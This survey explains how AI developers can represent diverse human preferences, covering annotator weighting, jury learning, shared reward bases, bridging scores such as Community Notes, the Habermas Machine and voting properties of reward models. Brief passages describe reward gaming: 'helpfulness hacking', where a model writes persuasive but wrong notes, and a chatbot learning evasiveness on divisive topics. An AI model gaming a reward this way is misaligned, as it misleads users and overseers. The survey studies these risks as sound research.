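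Copying data has the same effect as weighting it. Eckman, Ma and colleagues tested this in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) by simulating two equally common types of people, one more likely than the other to find tweets offensive. When the training set had six labels per tweet from the less sensitive type and three from the other, the classifier underestimated how many people would object. Duplicating the three labels removed most of this error. Accuracy on yes-or-no labels hardly changed across versions, so a developer who checked only accuracy wouldn't have noticed the underrepresentation. Duplication didn't clearly help with hate speech, which few people had reported in the original data.

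Sana and colleagues tried weighting on real preferences. They calculated each PRISM rater's chance of being selected for a citizens' panel that matched US adults on seven traits, such as age and religion. They trained one model on all 1,394 raters' preferences, weighted by these chances, and another on those of a single 145-person panel. GPT-5.2 then judged the models' answers against the principles of Anthropic's public constitution. The weighted model beat one trained without weights 52.0 percent of the time, and the panel's model beat it 61.8 percent of the time.

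Demographic representation, which the researchers credit, can't easily explain why the panel did so much better. They prove that the panel's loss, averaged over all the panels they might have drawn, equals the weighted loss. They tested only one panel, so it may have been a lucky draw. Training also went through the panel's comparisons about 20 times, compared with twice for the full dataset, although the models ranked in the same order when the researchers shortened the panel's training. Even the 2-point gain from weighting may not come from demographics, because the unweighted model also gave more influence to people who supplied more comparisons.

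Demographic weights can correct only for traits that affect people's answers. Ali and colleagues found only small differences between models trained on contrasting groups' ratings. Changing the mix of two groups would usually matter less than replacing one with the other, so weighting that dataset by the same traits would probably have little effect.

### Giving some groups more say

Matching the panel to a population gives everyone equal influence, and outsiders can check the panel's makeup against a census. The developer still has to choose the population, which could be a country's adults or a product's users. A small group can also be outvoted every time. Suppose a religious minority makes up 10 percent of the population, and 80 percent of its members find a reply insulting, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. On a representative panel, 26 percent would find the reply insulting,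 but that would rise to 50 percent if the minority had half the seats.

One reason to give a group extra seats is that its members may know more about the subject. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) suggests that LGBTQ+ people may be better informed about transphobic comments than the general public. Another reason is that the group may have more to lose. In that case, extra seats are a crude substitute for strength of preference, which developers can't easily compare between people.

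The objection to giving some people more say is that it gives others less, often because of a disputed judgment. Gay people and religious conservatives might each claim to be the group most affected by a reply about same-sex marriage. The extra influence also goes to everyone in the group, including the 20 percent of the minority who don't find the reply insulting. A developer could instead require support from every group, which avoids deciding how many seats each deserves but can give a small group a veto.

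A panel that matches the population is easier to defend as a default. Giving a group extra seats requires a reason specific to the question, such as relevant experience, and that reason is more credible if the developer gives it before seeing how the extra seats would change the vote.

### Predicting each person and choosing the panel later

If the group weights are part of the loss, changing them requires retraining the model. Annotator-level models avoid this by predicting each person's label separately. *What Majority Labels Hide* describes several designs, including one with a separate output for each annotator and others that learn a list of numbers to represent each annotator. Jury learning added the idea of composing a panel from these predictions after training.

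Gordon and colleagues used a dataset in which 17,280 people rated 107,620 social media comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Each comment had five ratings. The model takes a comment's text, the identity of a rater and the rater's groups, such as race, gender and political affiliation. It combines these in a network designed for recommender systems, which predict what a customer will like. The group information helps when a rater has rated few comments, and the rater's identity lets the model learn how that person differs from others in the same groups.

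To judge a new comment, a developer specifies what kind of person should fill each seat on a jury, which usually has 12 seats. The software draws matching people at random from the dataset, predicts their ratings and averages them. It does this for 100 juries and takes the median of their averages as the verdict. A comment counts as toxic if the median is at least 1. If five juries averaged 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0, the median would be 1.1, so the comment would count as toxic. The median limits the effect of a jury whose members the model predicts badly, such as the one that averaged 3.0.

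Giving groups jury seats works much like weighting them. In the first example, giving each group six of the 12 seats has the same effect on average as weights of 0.625 and 2.5. Drawing 100 juries doesn't restore the lost precision, because the jurors from group 2 always come from the same 20 people.

The developer can also vary the jury by subject, for example by reserving six seats for women when a comment mentions #MeToo. Another tool finds the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. Suppose the model predicts ratings of 0.8 for everyone in one group and 1.5 for everyone in another. With nine jurors from the first group and three from the second, the average is 0.975 and the verdict is that the comment is not toxic. Moving one seat to the second group raises the average to 1.03 and reverses the verdict.

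### How well jury learning works

Gordon and colleagues first tested predictions of individual ratings on comments left out of training. The average error was 0.90 for a standard model that makes one prediction per comment, 0.81 for a model that was also given the rater's groups, and 0.61 for the full model. Group membership therefore accounted for less than a third of the improvement.

One test used 550 comments, each rated by ten people, and treated each comment's raters as its jury. The jury model predicted the jury's average rating with an error of 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard model. The jury model was given the identities of the ten raters, an advantage it would also have in normal use. But the test doesn't show how well the predicted jurors represent anyone outside the dataset.

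To see what juries people would choose, the researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose one each and analyzed 16 of the results. The share of nonwhite jurors was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, and the share of nonbinary jurors was 31.5 times as large. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from those of the standard model. Two raters disagreed 46.4 percent of the time about the comments whose verdicts changed, compared with 37.2 percent for the others.

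The 13.6 percent figure probably overstates the effect of choosing different jurors, because the researchers changed the model as well as the jury. Two models can disagree about borderline comments even if they represent the same people. The researchers could have isolated the effect of the moderators' choices by using the same jury model to compare the moderators' juries with a jury that matched the original dataset.

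One might expect predictions to be worst for small groups, but the errors by race don't show this:

| Raters | Number | Error, standard model | Error, jury learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,087 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Black | 1,774 | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Asian | 817 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Hispanic | 424 | 0.87 | 0.57 |

The smallest of these groups had the lowest error under jury learning, and predictions improved most for Black raters, whom the standard model had predicted worst. But the researchers had to drop about 4 percent of the seat specifications because the moderators had asked for more people with a given combination of traits than the dataset contained.

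Later work suggests that how well a model predicts a person's ratings depends more on whether that person disagrees with others than on whether they belong to a small group. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) compared several types of annotator-level models on a large collection of datasets. The models did better on people who usually agreed with others, but not significantly better on people who had supplied more ratings. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) likewise found notably worse predictions for workers who often disagreed with the majority, the kind of people a developer would most want a jury to represent accurately.

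*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a newer model for the same task that trained about twice as fast as jury learning. It did significantly better than jury learning on safety ratings and about the same on toxicity and politeness.

### Building each person from shared rewards

Jury learning predicts labels for existing comments. To choose between a chatbot's responses, a developer needs a reward function for each juror, but most people supply too few comparisons to train one from scratch. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, solve this with reward bases, a small set of reward functions that everyone shares. Each person's reward is a weighted mix of them:

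$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,R_k(x,y)$$

$R_k$ is the $k$-th shared function, $K$ is the number of shared functions, and $w_{ik}$ is how much person $i$ cares about $R_k$. Suppose response A scores 2 on the first function and 0 on the second, while response B scores 0 and 1. Someone with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gives A a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.4. Someone with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 gives A 0.4 and B 0.8, so they prefer B.

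The software learns the shared functions and each person's weights together from pairwise preferences. For a new person, it keeps the functions fixed and learns only that person's weights, which takes far less data. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) uses a similar design and suggests that each shared feature can represent a criterion people use to judge responses.

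A bug inflated LoRe's published accuracy, as Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. The code saved preferred responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so the model could identify the preferred response by its punctuation. With the bug fixed, accuracy fell from about 98 to 59 percent, no better than the general reward model LoRe started from.

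Eldagla and colleagues then tested a version that splits each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part, and allows negative weights so that one person can penalize what another rewards. On data from 200 Community Alignment participants, it was about 3 points more accurate than the general reward model. The gain came entirely from the shared part, since removing everyone's personal weights changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. For new people, weights learned from five comparisons were 1.2 points less accurate than the shared part alone, and more comparisons closed that gap but didn't produce a gain. On PRISM, personal weights had no reliable benefit either.

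The method can find differences when they are strong enough. When the researchers altered PRISM's data to create two groups with opposite preferences, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent. They caution that the real data may contain weaker differences, or differences that their representation of the text doesn't capture.

Information about individuals helped a lot in jury learning but not here, likely in part because jury learning predicts scores, so it can learn that a rater is strict or generous. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier research in which adjusting a toxicity model up or down for each rater made it far more accurate. Pairwise preferences cancel out such differences, so some of jury learning's success may come from predicting how strict people are.

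### A jury that changes with the population

Freedman, a coauthor of the reward basis test, proposes using such a jury to select a chatbot's answers in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026). The pipeline has three stages. First, the developer learns the shared functions and gives each juror $n$ a reward model

$$R_n = w_n V$$

where $V$ is the set of shared functions and $w_n$ the juror's weights. Next, the chatbot writes several candidate responses, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one the user sees. Finally, as public opinion changes, the developer collects a few comparisons from new people, learns their weights and adds them to the jury. The expensive part, learning $V$, happens only once.

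Freedman tested this on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, using six moral concerns, including care, authority and purity, as the shared functions. Freedman set by hand how much each century's population valued each concern. After 20 comparisons per person, the estimated reward models ranked between 86 and 91 percent of response pairs in the same order as the true ones.

Juries of 30 then voted on responses to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. The table identifies by number the gender equality response that won most often over 200 random draws of each jury. Plurality counts first choices, and instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest. The Borda count gives a response one point for each response ranked below it, and Copeland's method favors the response that wins the most head-to-head contests.

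| Jury | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda count | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16th century | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 20th century | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 21st century | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mixed | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Across the three questions, the voting rule made a difference in two of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century, and in two of three cases with mixed juries. On gender equality, the mixed jury's usual winner won only 55 to 67 percent of the draws, depending on the rule, so the result often depended on which jurors the software happened to pick.

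Jurors from different centuries chose different answers largely because Freedman had given them different values. The experiment shows that the pipeline can turn differences in values into different decisions, but not that it would find such differences in real people. If personal weights add as little as they did on PRISM and Community Alignment, jurors would rank responses almost identically, and it would hardly matter which jurors were chosen.

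Freedman also shows how far a jury can fall behind the population if it keeps everyone recruited in the last $\omega$ rounds:

$$\text{tracking error} \le \text{estimation error} + \text{sampling error} + \frac{(\omega - 1)\,\delta}{2}$$

Estimation error comes from getting jurors' weights wrong, and sampling error from having a limited number of jurors. The last term is the effect of outdated opinions, where $\delta$ is the most the population's values can shift in one round. If $\delta$ is 0.1, keeping five rounds of jurors can add as much as 0.2. Keeping only the latest round adds nothing, but the smaller jury will usually have more sampling error.

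This guarantee covers only values that the original shared functions can express. If people start to care about something that none of the functions measures, new jurors' weights can't represent it, and the developer would have to learn the functions again. The functions could also miss a minority's concern that was too rare in the original data.

### Who chooses the jurors

Predicted jurors haven't agreed to serve, and someone who rated 20 comments may not know that a model is predicting their votes on thousands of others. They can't ask questions, hear another juror's argument or refuse to take part. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out deliberation. They also warn that building a diverse jury may require private information, such as jurors' sexual orientation, which an attacker might recover. Developers could ask people for permission to predict their votes, show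 them a sample of the predictions and let them correct the predictions or withdraw.

The jurors' consent wouldn't limit the power of whoever assigns the seats. Gordon and colleagues note that a jury of racists would produce a racist model, and that a platform could use a jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. Freedman warns that a process can look democratic while producing unrepresentative results. A developer who dislikes a verdict can also use the search for the smallest jury change that would reverse it to find which seat to reassign.

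Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting anyone test how other juries would decide. They compare the resulting debate to a challenge in a US court, where a party can object to the removal of a juror. Developers could make manipulation harder by choosing the composition and voting rule before seeing any verdicts, and by reporting how often another random draw of jurors would change the result.

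## Can a model predict what opposing groups would both endorse?

A developer can use bridging instead of deciding how many jury seats each group deserves. Bridging scores an item by the support it gets from people who usually disagree, rather than by its total support. If people have already voted on a statement, the developer can calculate this score from their votes. For a new response, a model has to predict the votes first.

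### Scoring statements that people have voted on

Suppose a consultation has two opinion groups, one of 80 people and one of 20, and everyone votes. Statement 1 gets 76 agree votes from the larger group and 2 from the smaller. Statement 2 gets 56 and 14, respectively.

| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in the larger group | 95% | 70% |
| Agreement in the smaller group | 10% | 70% |
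| Total support | 78% | 70% |
| Lowest agreement in any group | 10% | 70% |
| Polis's group-informed consensus | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Note term in the Community Notes model | 0.52 | 0.70 |

Statement 1 has more total support, but all three bridging scores favor statement 2. The simplest of them is the lowest agreement rate in any group. The next is the Polis score that Anthropic used to select statements for its public constitution, which multiplies the groups' estimated agreement rates. Small and colleagues call it group-aware consensus and write it as

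$$C(s) = \prod_{g} \frac{1 + A_g(s)}{2 + N_g(s)}$$

where $A_g(s)$ is the number of agree votes that group $g$ gave statement $s$ and $N_g(s)$ is the number of all its votes on that statement. For statement 1, this is 77/82 × 3/22, or 0.13.

The two scores usually give similar results. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found that the lowest group's rate closely tracked the product in Polis data. However, they can rank statements differently. A statement with 90 and 60 percent agreement in two groups has a higher product than one with 65 percent in both, but its lowest rate is lower. The product also shrinks as the number of groups grows. Agreement of 85 percent in every group gives a product of 0.72 with two groups but 0.44 with five, so a cutoff chosen for one consultation may not suit another with a different number of groups.

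Both scores require the developer to define the groups first, by demographics or by how people voted. Using many small groups makes the lowest rate unreliable. Suppose 20 groups have ten voters each, and every voter has an 80 percent chance of agreeing. Almost half the time, at least one group will show agreement of 50 percent or less by chance.

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) ranked statements by the lowest rate but acknowledges that this ignores the groups' sizes and depends entirely on the least agreeable one. It proposes a more flexible score in which group $g$ has the weight

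$$e^{\alpha(b - a_g)}\, s_g^{\beta}$$

Here $a_g$ is the group's agreement rate, $b$ is the lowest rate in any group, and $s_g$ is the group's share of the participants. When $\alpha$ is 0 and $\beta$ is 1, the weighted average equals total support. As $\alpha$ grows, the average approaches the lowest group's rate. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, statement 1 scores 0.46 and statement 2 still scores 0.70. The developer's choice of $\alpha$ determines how easily a small group can block a statement.

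### How Community Notes separates support from viewpoint

Community Notes on X doesn't need predefined groups. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the model that predicts these ratings:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

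The global term $\mu$ reflects how helpful people find notes in general, and the rater term $i_u$ reflects how generous rater $u$ is. The factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which in practice runs roughly from left to right. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note term $i_n$ is the support that remains after the model accounts for the other terms. The software learns all these numbers from the ratings by matrix factorization.

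We can apply the model to the two statements by counting an agree vote as 1 and a disagree vote as 0, and setting the global and rater terms to zero. We give everyone in the larger group a viewpoint of 1 and everyone in the smaller group a viewpoint of −1. For statement 1, $i_n + f_n$ should then be close to 0.95 and $i_n - f_n$ close to 0.10. The note term $i_n$ is therefore about 0.52, halfway between the two groups' agreement rates, however large each group is.

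Because the note term is close to an average of the two sides, it can still be high when one side supports a statement much more than the other. A statement with 100 percent agreement on one side and 50 percent on the other would score about 0.75, higher than statement 2.

The penalties on large numbers matter when only one side has rated a note. Suppose ten people with a viewpoint of 1 all rate a note helpful, and nobody on the other side rates it. Any note term and note viewpoint that add up to 1 would fit these ratings. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reports that the penalty on the square of the note term is five times as large as the penalty on the square of the viewpoint, so the total penalty is smallest with a note term of about 0.17 and a viewpoint of about 0.83. If five people on the other side also rate the note helpful, the note term rises to 0.99. X typically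 requires a note term of at least 0.40 to publish a note, and this note would reach that threshold only with the second group's ratings.

Until February 2022, X used a form of majority rule, labeling a note helpful if at least 84 percent of raters found it helpful. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared 8,805 notes from before and after X replaced this rule. The estimated viewpoints of raters and notes became less sharply divided into two camps, although raters' interactions became more negative overall. Independent evaluators gave the later notes higher scores on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The new rule also left more notes without a label. X was growing at the same time, so the rule may not have caused all of these changes.

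A single scale of viewpoints may be too simple. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that a second scale clearly improved predictions of ratings left out of the fit, while a third added almost nothing. They interpret the second scale as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID and Ukraine were furthest out on it. They also estimated raters' positions from their ratings on other topics, then used those positions to predict ratings of COVID and Ukraine notes. The second scale improved these predictions more than the first, so it seems to reflect a real difference in viewpoint. It is less certain that this difference is specifically about institutions, because the second scale in this test only weakly matched the one in the main analysis.

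Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided left from right, X published 71.5 percent of those that also divided people least on the second scale, but only 11.7 percent of those that divided people most. Adding the second scale left the rejected notes' terms low, so they would still have failed under the present rule, and the gap doesn't show that X was wrong to reject them. But a model with one scale treats them as having limited appeal, although people at one end of the second scale found them helpful. A developer who wants to bridge both divides would have to require agreement across each, and even fewer items would pass.

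Organized raters can also distort the score. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, showed that coordinated accounts could make opposing sides appear to agree when they did not. X has since added safeguards.

The different scores can be used together. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn et al., 2025) describes work with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza held separate dialogues before a joint one. Participants wrote statements and voted on some of each other's, and software predicted the missing votes.

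The organizers shortlisted any statement that scored well on either its lowest predicted agreement rate across demographic groups or the Community Notes model. If they had used only the first score, a wrong prediction about one small group could have eliminated a statement that bridged the main divide. A language model then combined the shortlisted statements into clearer ones, experts reviewed them, and the participants voted again. Every final statement had at least 84 percent agreement on each side. This result doesn't depend on the earlier predictions being right, because the participants voted on the final wording. However, they were already committed to peacebuilding, so the wider public might well have agreed less.

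### Writing statements for a divided group

The peacebuilders could check the new wording by voting again, but a developer choosing among thousands of new texts needs a model that predicts what people would say about each one. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built one for small groups discussing British politics. They recruited 3,211 people in 746 groups.

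Everyone in a group wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model read the opinions and drafted 16 possible consensus statements. A reward model then predicted how much each person would agree with each draft. It received the question, the draft and that person's opinion, so the same draft could score high for one person and low for another. The software selected the draft with the highest average score across the group.

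To train the reward model, the researchers had participants rate six drafts from 1 to 7, which gave up to 15 pairs per person. They removed pairs with tied ratings. Participants had rated every draft twice, so the researchers could also remove people whose ratings were inconsistent. The model learned to predict which draft in each pair a person with a given opinion would prefer.

Participants preferred the selected statements to those of ordinary prompted models more than 70 percent of the time. The selection step alone made a smaller but statistically significant difference. Participants also preferred their favorite AI statement to their favorite opinion from another group member 65 percent of the time. This was a fairly easy comparison because the group members had written to explain their own views, not to find agreement. In groups initially divided on a question, everyone at least mildly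 agreed with a selected statement 40.8 percent of the time.

Bakker and colleagues also tested whether the statements reflected the group's opinions or were just generally appealing. They secretly left some people's opinions out when generating statements. Those people agreed with the statements 0.47 points less on the seven-point scale than the others, but rated their quality about the same. The statements therefore seem to have depended on the opinions used to generate them.

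Selecting statements by the least satisfied person's predicted agreement, instead of the average, made no reliable difference to anyone's ratings. Perhaps the 16 drafts were too similar, or the reward model couldn't predict small differences between them.

A consensus statement can also omit someone's main point. In one group, a participant wanted lower speed limits because driving fast causes pollution. A second wanted lower limits in built-up areas and better enforcement, and a third thought the limits were mostly fine. According to the consensus statement, current limits were appropriate, enforcement should be stricter, and people should be taught how speed affects pollution. This included the first participant's concern about pollution but rejected their call for lower limits. The researchers picked this example at random from statements on divisive questions, so such omissions probably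 aren't rare.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, added a second round in which participants could object to the result. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

1. Each participant writes an opinion.
2. A language model drafts a number of group statements, for example 32.
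3. A personalized reward model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the best drafts.
5. Participants rank several of these, and the winner goes back to the group.
6. Participants write critiques, and the system uses them to produce revised statements in the same way.
7. Participants rank the revised statements, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

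The whole process took about 15 minutes per question. Using rankings instead of average scores avoids comparing how strongly different people hold their preferences, and gives participants less to gain by exaggerating.

But a vote among predicted rankings doesn't guarantee bridging. The Habermas Machine used the Schulze method, which chooses the option that beats every other one head to head, if one exists. In the invented case of the hundred participants, it would choose response A, which wins both contests by 55 to 45 even though 45 people rank it last. A developer who wants to protect minorities would need a different voting rule.

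Tessler and colleagues report that the machine's first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while its revised statements gave minorities more weight than their share. One possible reason is that people who disagreed with the first statement had more to say in their critiques.

The 5,734 participants in the experiments preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased, according to *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, gives the preference rate as more than 56 percent, modestly above the 50 percent expected by chance. The AI also took seconds to produce a statement, compared with minutes for human mediators. Groups were less divided after the process, and the main findings held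 in a sample that matched the UK population.

The system depends on how well the reward model predicts each person's ranking. Tessler and colleagues report that their reward model did better than a much larger general-purpose language model, mainly because they had trained it on participants' own rankings. They also found that the simulated vote, meaning the predictions and the voting rule together, contributed most to the statements' popularity. These results suggest that the predictions are useful on the whole, but not that they are equally good for everyone. The model's only information about a participant's views is what that participant wrote, so it may misjudge people who write little or use nonstandard English. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions.

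Zaghouani summarizes several critics who argue that aiming for agreement produces a shallow consensus and hides conflicts between values. He proposes that every statement include a line naming what the group still disagrees about, and that the score reward coverage of minority views and penalize omitting important critiques. This would address the problem in the speed limit example, but he hasn't yet tested it.

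The experiments had at most five people per group, and the risk of bland statements probably grows with group size. Tessler and colleagues warn that maximizing endorsement among thousands of people might produce short statements with very little content. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in stages. But if a tenth of the population shares an unusual view, each table might have only one person who holds it. If the tables' statements leave that view out, the later stages won't include it.

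Vague wording may be less of an advantage than critics fear. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* found that more ambiguous statements did no better on a bridging score in four Polis datasets, and sometimes did worse. But people wrote those statements to express their opinions, and a model trained to maximize the score might find kinds of vagueness they hadn't tried.

### Using a bridging score as a training reward

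So far, these systems have used predictions to choose among texts that a model had already written. A developer could also train the model itself, using the bridging score of the predicted ratings as the reward.

In *Supernotes*, De, Baxter and colleagues (2024) built most of the parts needed to predict which Community Notes opposing groups would both endorse. They focused on posts where users had proposed notes but none had enough support to appear, about nine in ten of all posts with proposed notes. A language model combined the existing notes into 100 new drafts. A neural network trained on Community Notes ratings then predicted how a random jury of raters would judge each draft, using each rater's generosity and viewpoint. The Community Notes formula turned the predicted ratings into a score, and the highest-scoring draft won if it was neutral in tone, avoided speculation and added no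 new links.

The predictions of individual ratings scored 0.85 on a measure where guessing would score 0.5. By combining the predictions, the researchers correctly identified the most helpful existing note on a post 70 percent of the time, about twice as often as by guessing. In a separate experiment with 100 posts, participants preferred the new notes to the best existing ones 75.2 percent of the time. The selected drafts beat the same language model's unselected summaries only 61.5 percent of the time, so much of this preference came from the model's ability to combine notes.

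Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose the next step, which they call Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback. A reward model would predict the ratings of many different kinds of users, calculate the note term from them and use it as the reward. (*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for training on citation counts, which measure popularity and not agreement between opposing groups.)

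Li and colleagues expect that maximizing only the predicted score would make notes bland and alike, so they suggest also rewarding new styles and approaches. They also warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that are persuasive but wrong. Raters on both sides can share a mistaken belief, and a note that confirmed it would get a high bridging score.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) later tested AI-written notes with real raters on X. The study published 1,614 of these notes between November 2025 and January 2026 and compared them with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts. A language model wrote the AI notes by following a series of prompts, searching for evidence and filtering its own drafts, so the study didn't test training on the score. On the 0-to-1 rating scale, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher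 than the human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

Even so, X published only 13 percent of the AI notes, compared with 18 percent of the human ones. The AI notes usually appeared later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. The model's penalties pull a note's score toward zero when it has few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18. A developer who trains on such scores would have to collect a similar number of ratings for every response, or the reward will partly measure how many people saw each one.

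The share of notes that X publishes also varies by subject. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, it was 27 percent for notes about scams but only 9 percent for notes about COVID and vaccines. A chatbot trained on a bridging reward might learn to be direct about scams and evasive about vaccines, because an accurate answer about vaccines is less likely to please both sides. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that people should use bridging tools to explore what they have in common, not to make binding decisions. A developer could apply this advice by checking responses for accuracy first, using the bridging score only to choose among those that pass, and asking people from each side to judge a sample of the chosen responses.

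## Can a reward model represent disagreement without averaging it?

A bridging reward depends on predictions of how different people would judge a response. An ordinary reward model doesn't provide these predictions, because it is fitted to everyone's comparisons at once and gives each response a single score. Where people disagree, the fitting procedure in effect combines their preferences using a voting rule, which can favor a response that most people would vote against.

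### Fitting one score is a vote

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model can't see, such as who made a comparison. They proved that with hidden context, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by Borda count. Apart from scaling, the Borda count of response $a$ is its average share of support against the others:

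$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

Here $m$ is the number of responses and $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of responses comes up equally often, and that the model can give each response any score.

The proof starts from the best fit, where no small change to any reward can improve the loss. For every response, this requires

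$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

The left side adds up the response's predicted win rates and the right side adds up its actual ones. A response with a higher reward has higher predicted win rates, so its actual win rates must also have a higher total. That total is the Borda count. (Siththaranjan and colleagues include a penalty that keeps rewards finite; *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives the proof without it.)

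In the invented case, 55 participants rank A over B over C and 45 rank B over C over A. A gets two points from each of the 55, or 110. B gets 55 + 90 = 145, and C gets 45. B therefore wins, although 55 people prefer A to it. The fitted rewards are about 0 for A, 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C:

| Pair | Actual share for the first | Predicted, trained on all votes | Predicted, trained on majority winners only |
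|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% | Near 100% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% | Near 100% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% | Near 100% |

The model predicts that 63 percent of people prefer B to A, when only 45 percent do. More data wouldn't help, because no model that gives each option a single score can fit these votes. A has the same narrow lead over B and C, so the Bradley–Terry formula implies that B and C are evenly matched, but everyone prefers B to C. The best fit spreads the error across all three pairs.

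B is a defensible choice because nobody ranks it last, but it wins only because C is on the list. If participants had compared only A and B, A would have had a reward advantage of 0.20. The developer can therefore change the winner by adding a response that everyone considers worse than B.

The choice of labels can therefore change the winner. Soft labels, like training on every vote, favor B, while majority labels put A first.

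### When the theorem's assumptions fail

Real datasets rarely contain every pair equally often. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a response's Borda score as the fraction of its comparisons that it wins, so the score depends on which other responses it was compared with. If a developer collected 1,000 comparisons of A with B but only 100 of A with C and 100 of B with C, A would get the highest reward. The same happens whenever each pair involving C appears less than two-ninths as often as A with B.

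Gölz and colleagues describe the fitted reward as the utility of a "mythical user". They measure the resulting loss as the ratio of the best average utility a policy could achieve to the average utility RLHF achieves. If the developer doesn't choose the two responses in each pair independently, this ratio can be arbitrarily large.

Real reward models also can't score each response independently, because they infer scores from features of the text. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) proves that when the reward function is a polynomial of limited degree, Bradley–Terry training can rank a response below one that every voter considers worse. This can happen with only three voters, and a similar result holds for simple neural networks of limited width. Borda count never makes this mistake, so a real reward model can do worse than the theorem suggests.

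Developers can use voting rules other than Borda count, and *Differential Voting* (2026) constructs training losses that correspond to some of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pairwise shares are enough to apply Copeland's method, which would choose A here. But they aren't enough for a rule that needs people's first choices, such as plurality, so the developer would have to keep the full rankings.

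### Why people might misreport

Under Borda count, participants can help their favorite by ranking its strongest rival last. Suppose 36 of A's 55 supporters claim to prefer C to B. B loses 36 points and falls to 109, C rises to 81, and A wins with 110. B's supporters already rank A last, so they can't lower its score. But if 30 of them then rank C first, C wins with 111 points. B's supporters prefer C to A, but every participant prefers B to C.

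Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that one strategic participant can do almost unlimited damage in the worst case when the training method maximizes total welfare. In their example, a participant who disagrees with everyone else gains influence over the whole policy by exaggerating a preference about a response feature that nobody cares about.

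Removing every incentive to misreport preferences can greatly reduce average welfare. A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with $k$ participants, any strategyproof method can in the worst case achieve as little as $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare. Such a method must either always follow one particular person or always choose between the same two options. Their compromise estimates each participant's reward function separately, then takes the median of each weight across participants, which limits the effect of an extreme report. This is only approximately strategyproof, and it requires enough comparisons from each person to estimate a reward function.

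*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reaches a more reassuring result for people who would choose the same response every time they saw a given comparison. They can misreport only which response they prefer, not how strongly, so RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule that decides issue by issue. This result probably doesn't apply to the invented case, where the comparisons aren't separate issues because votes on B against C affect whether A wins.

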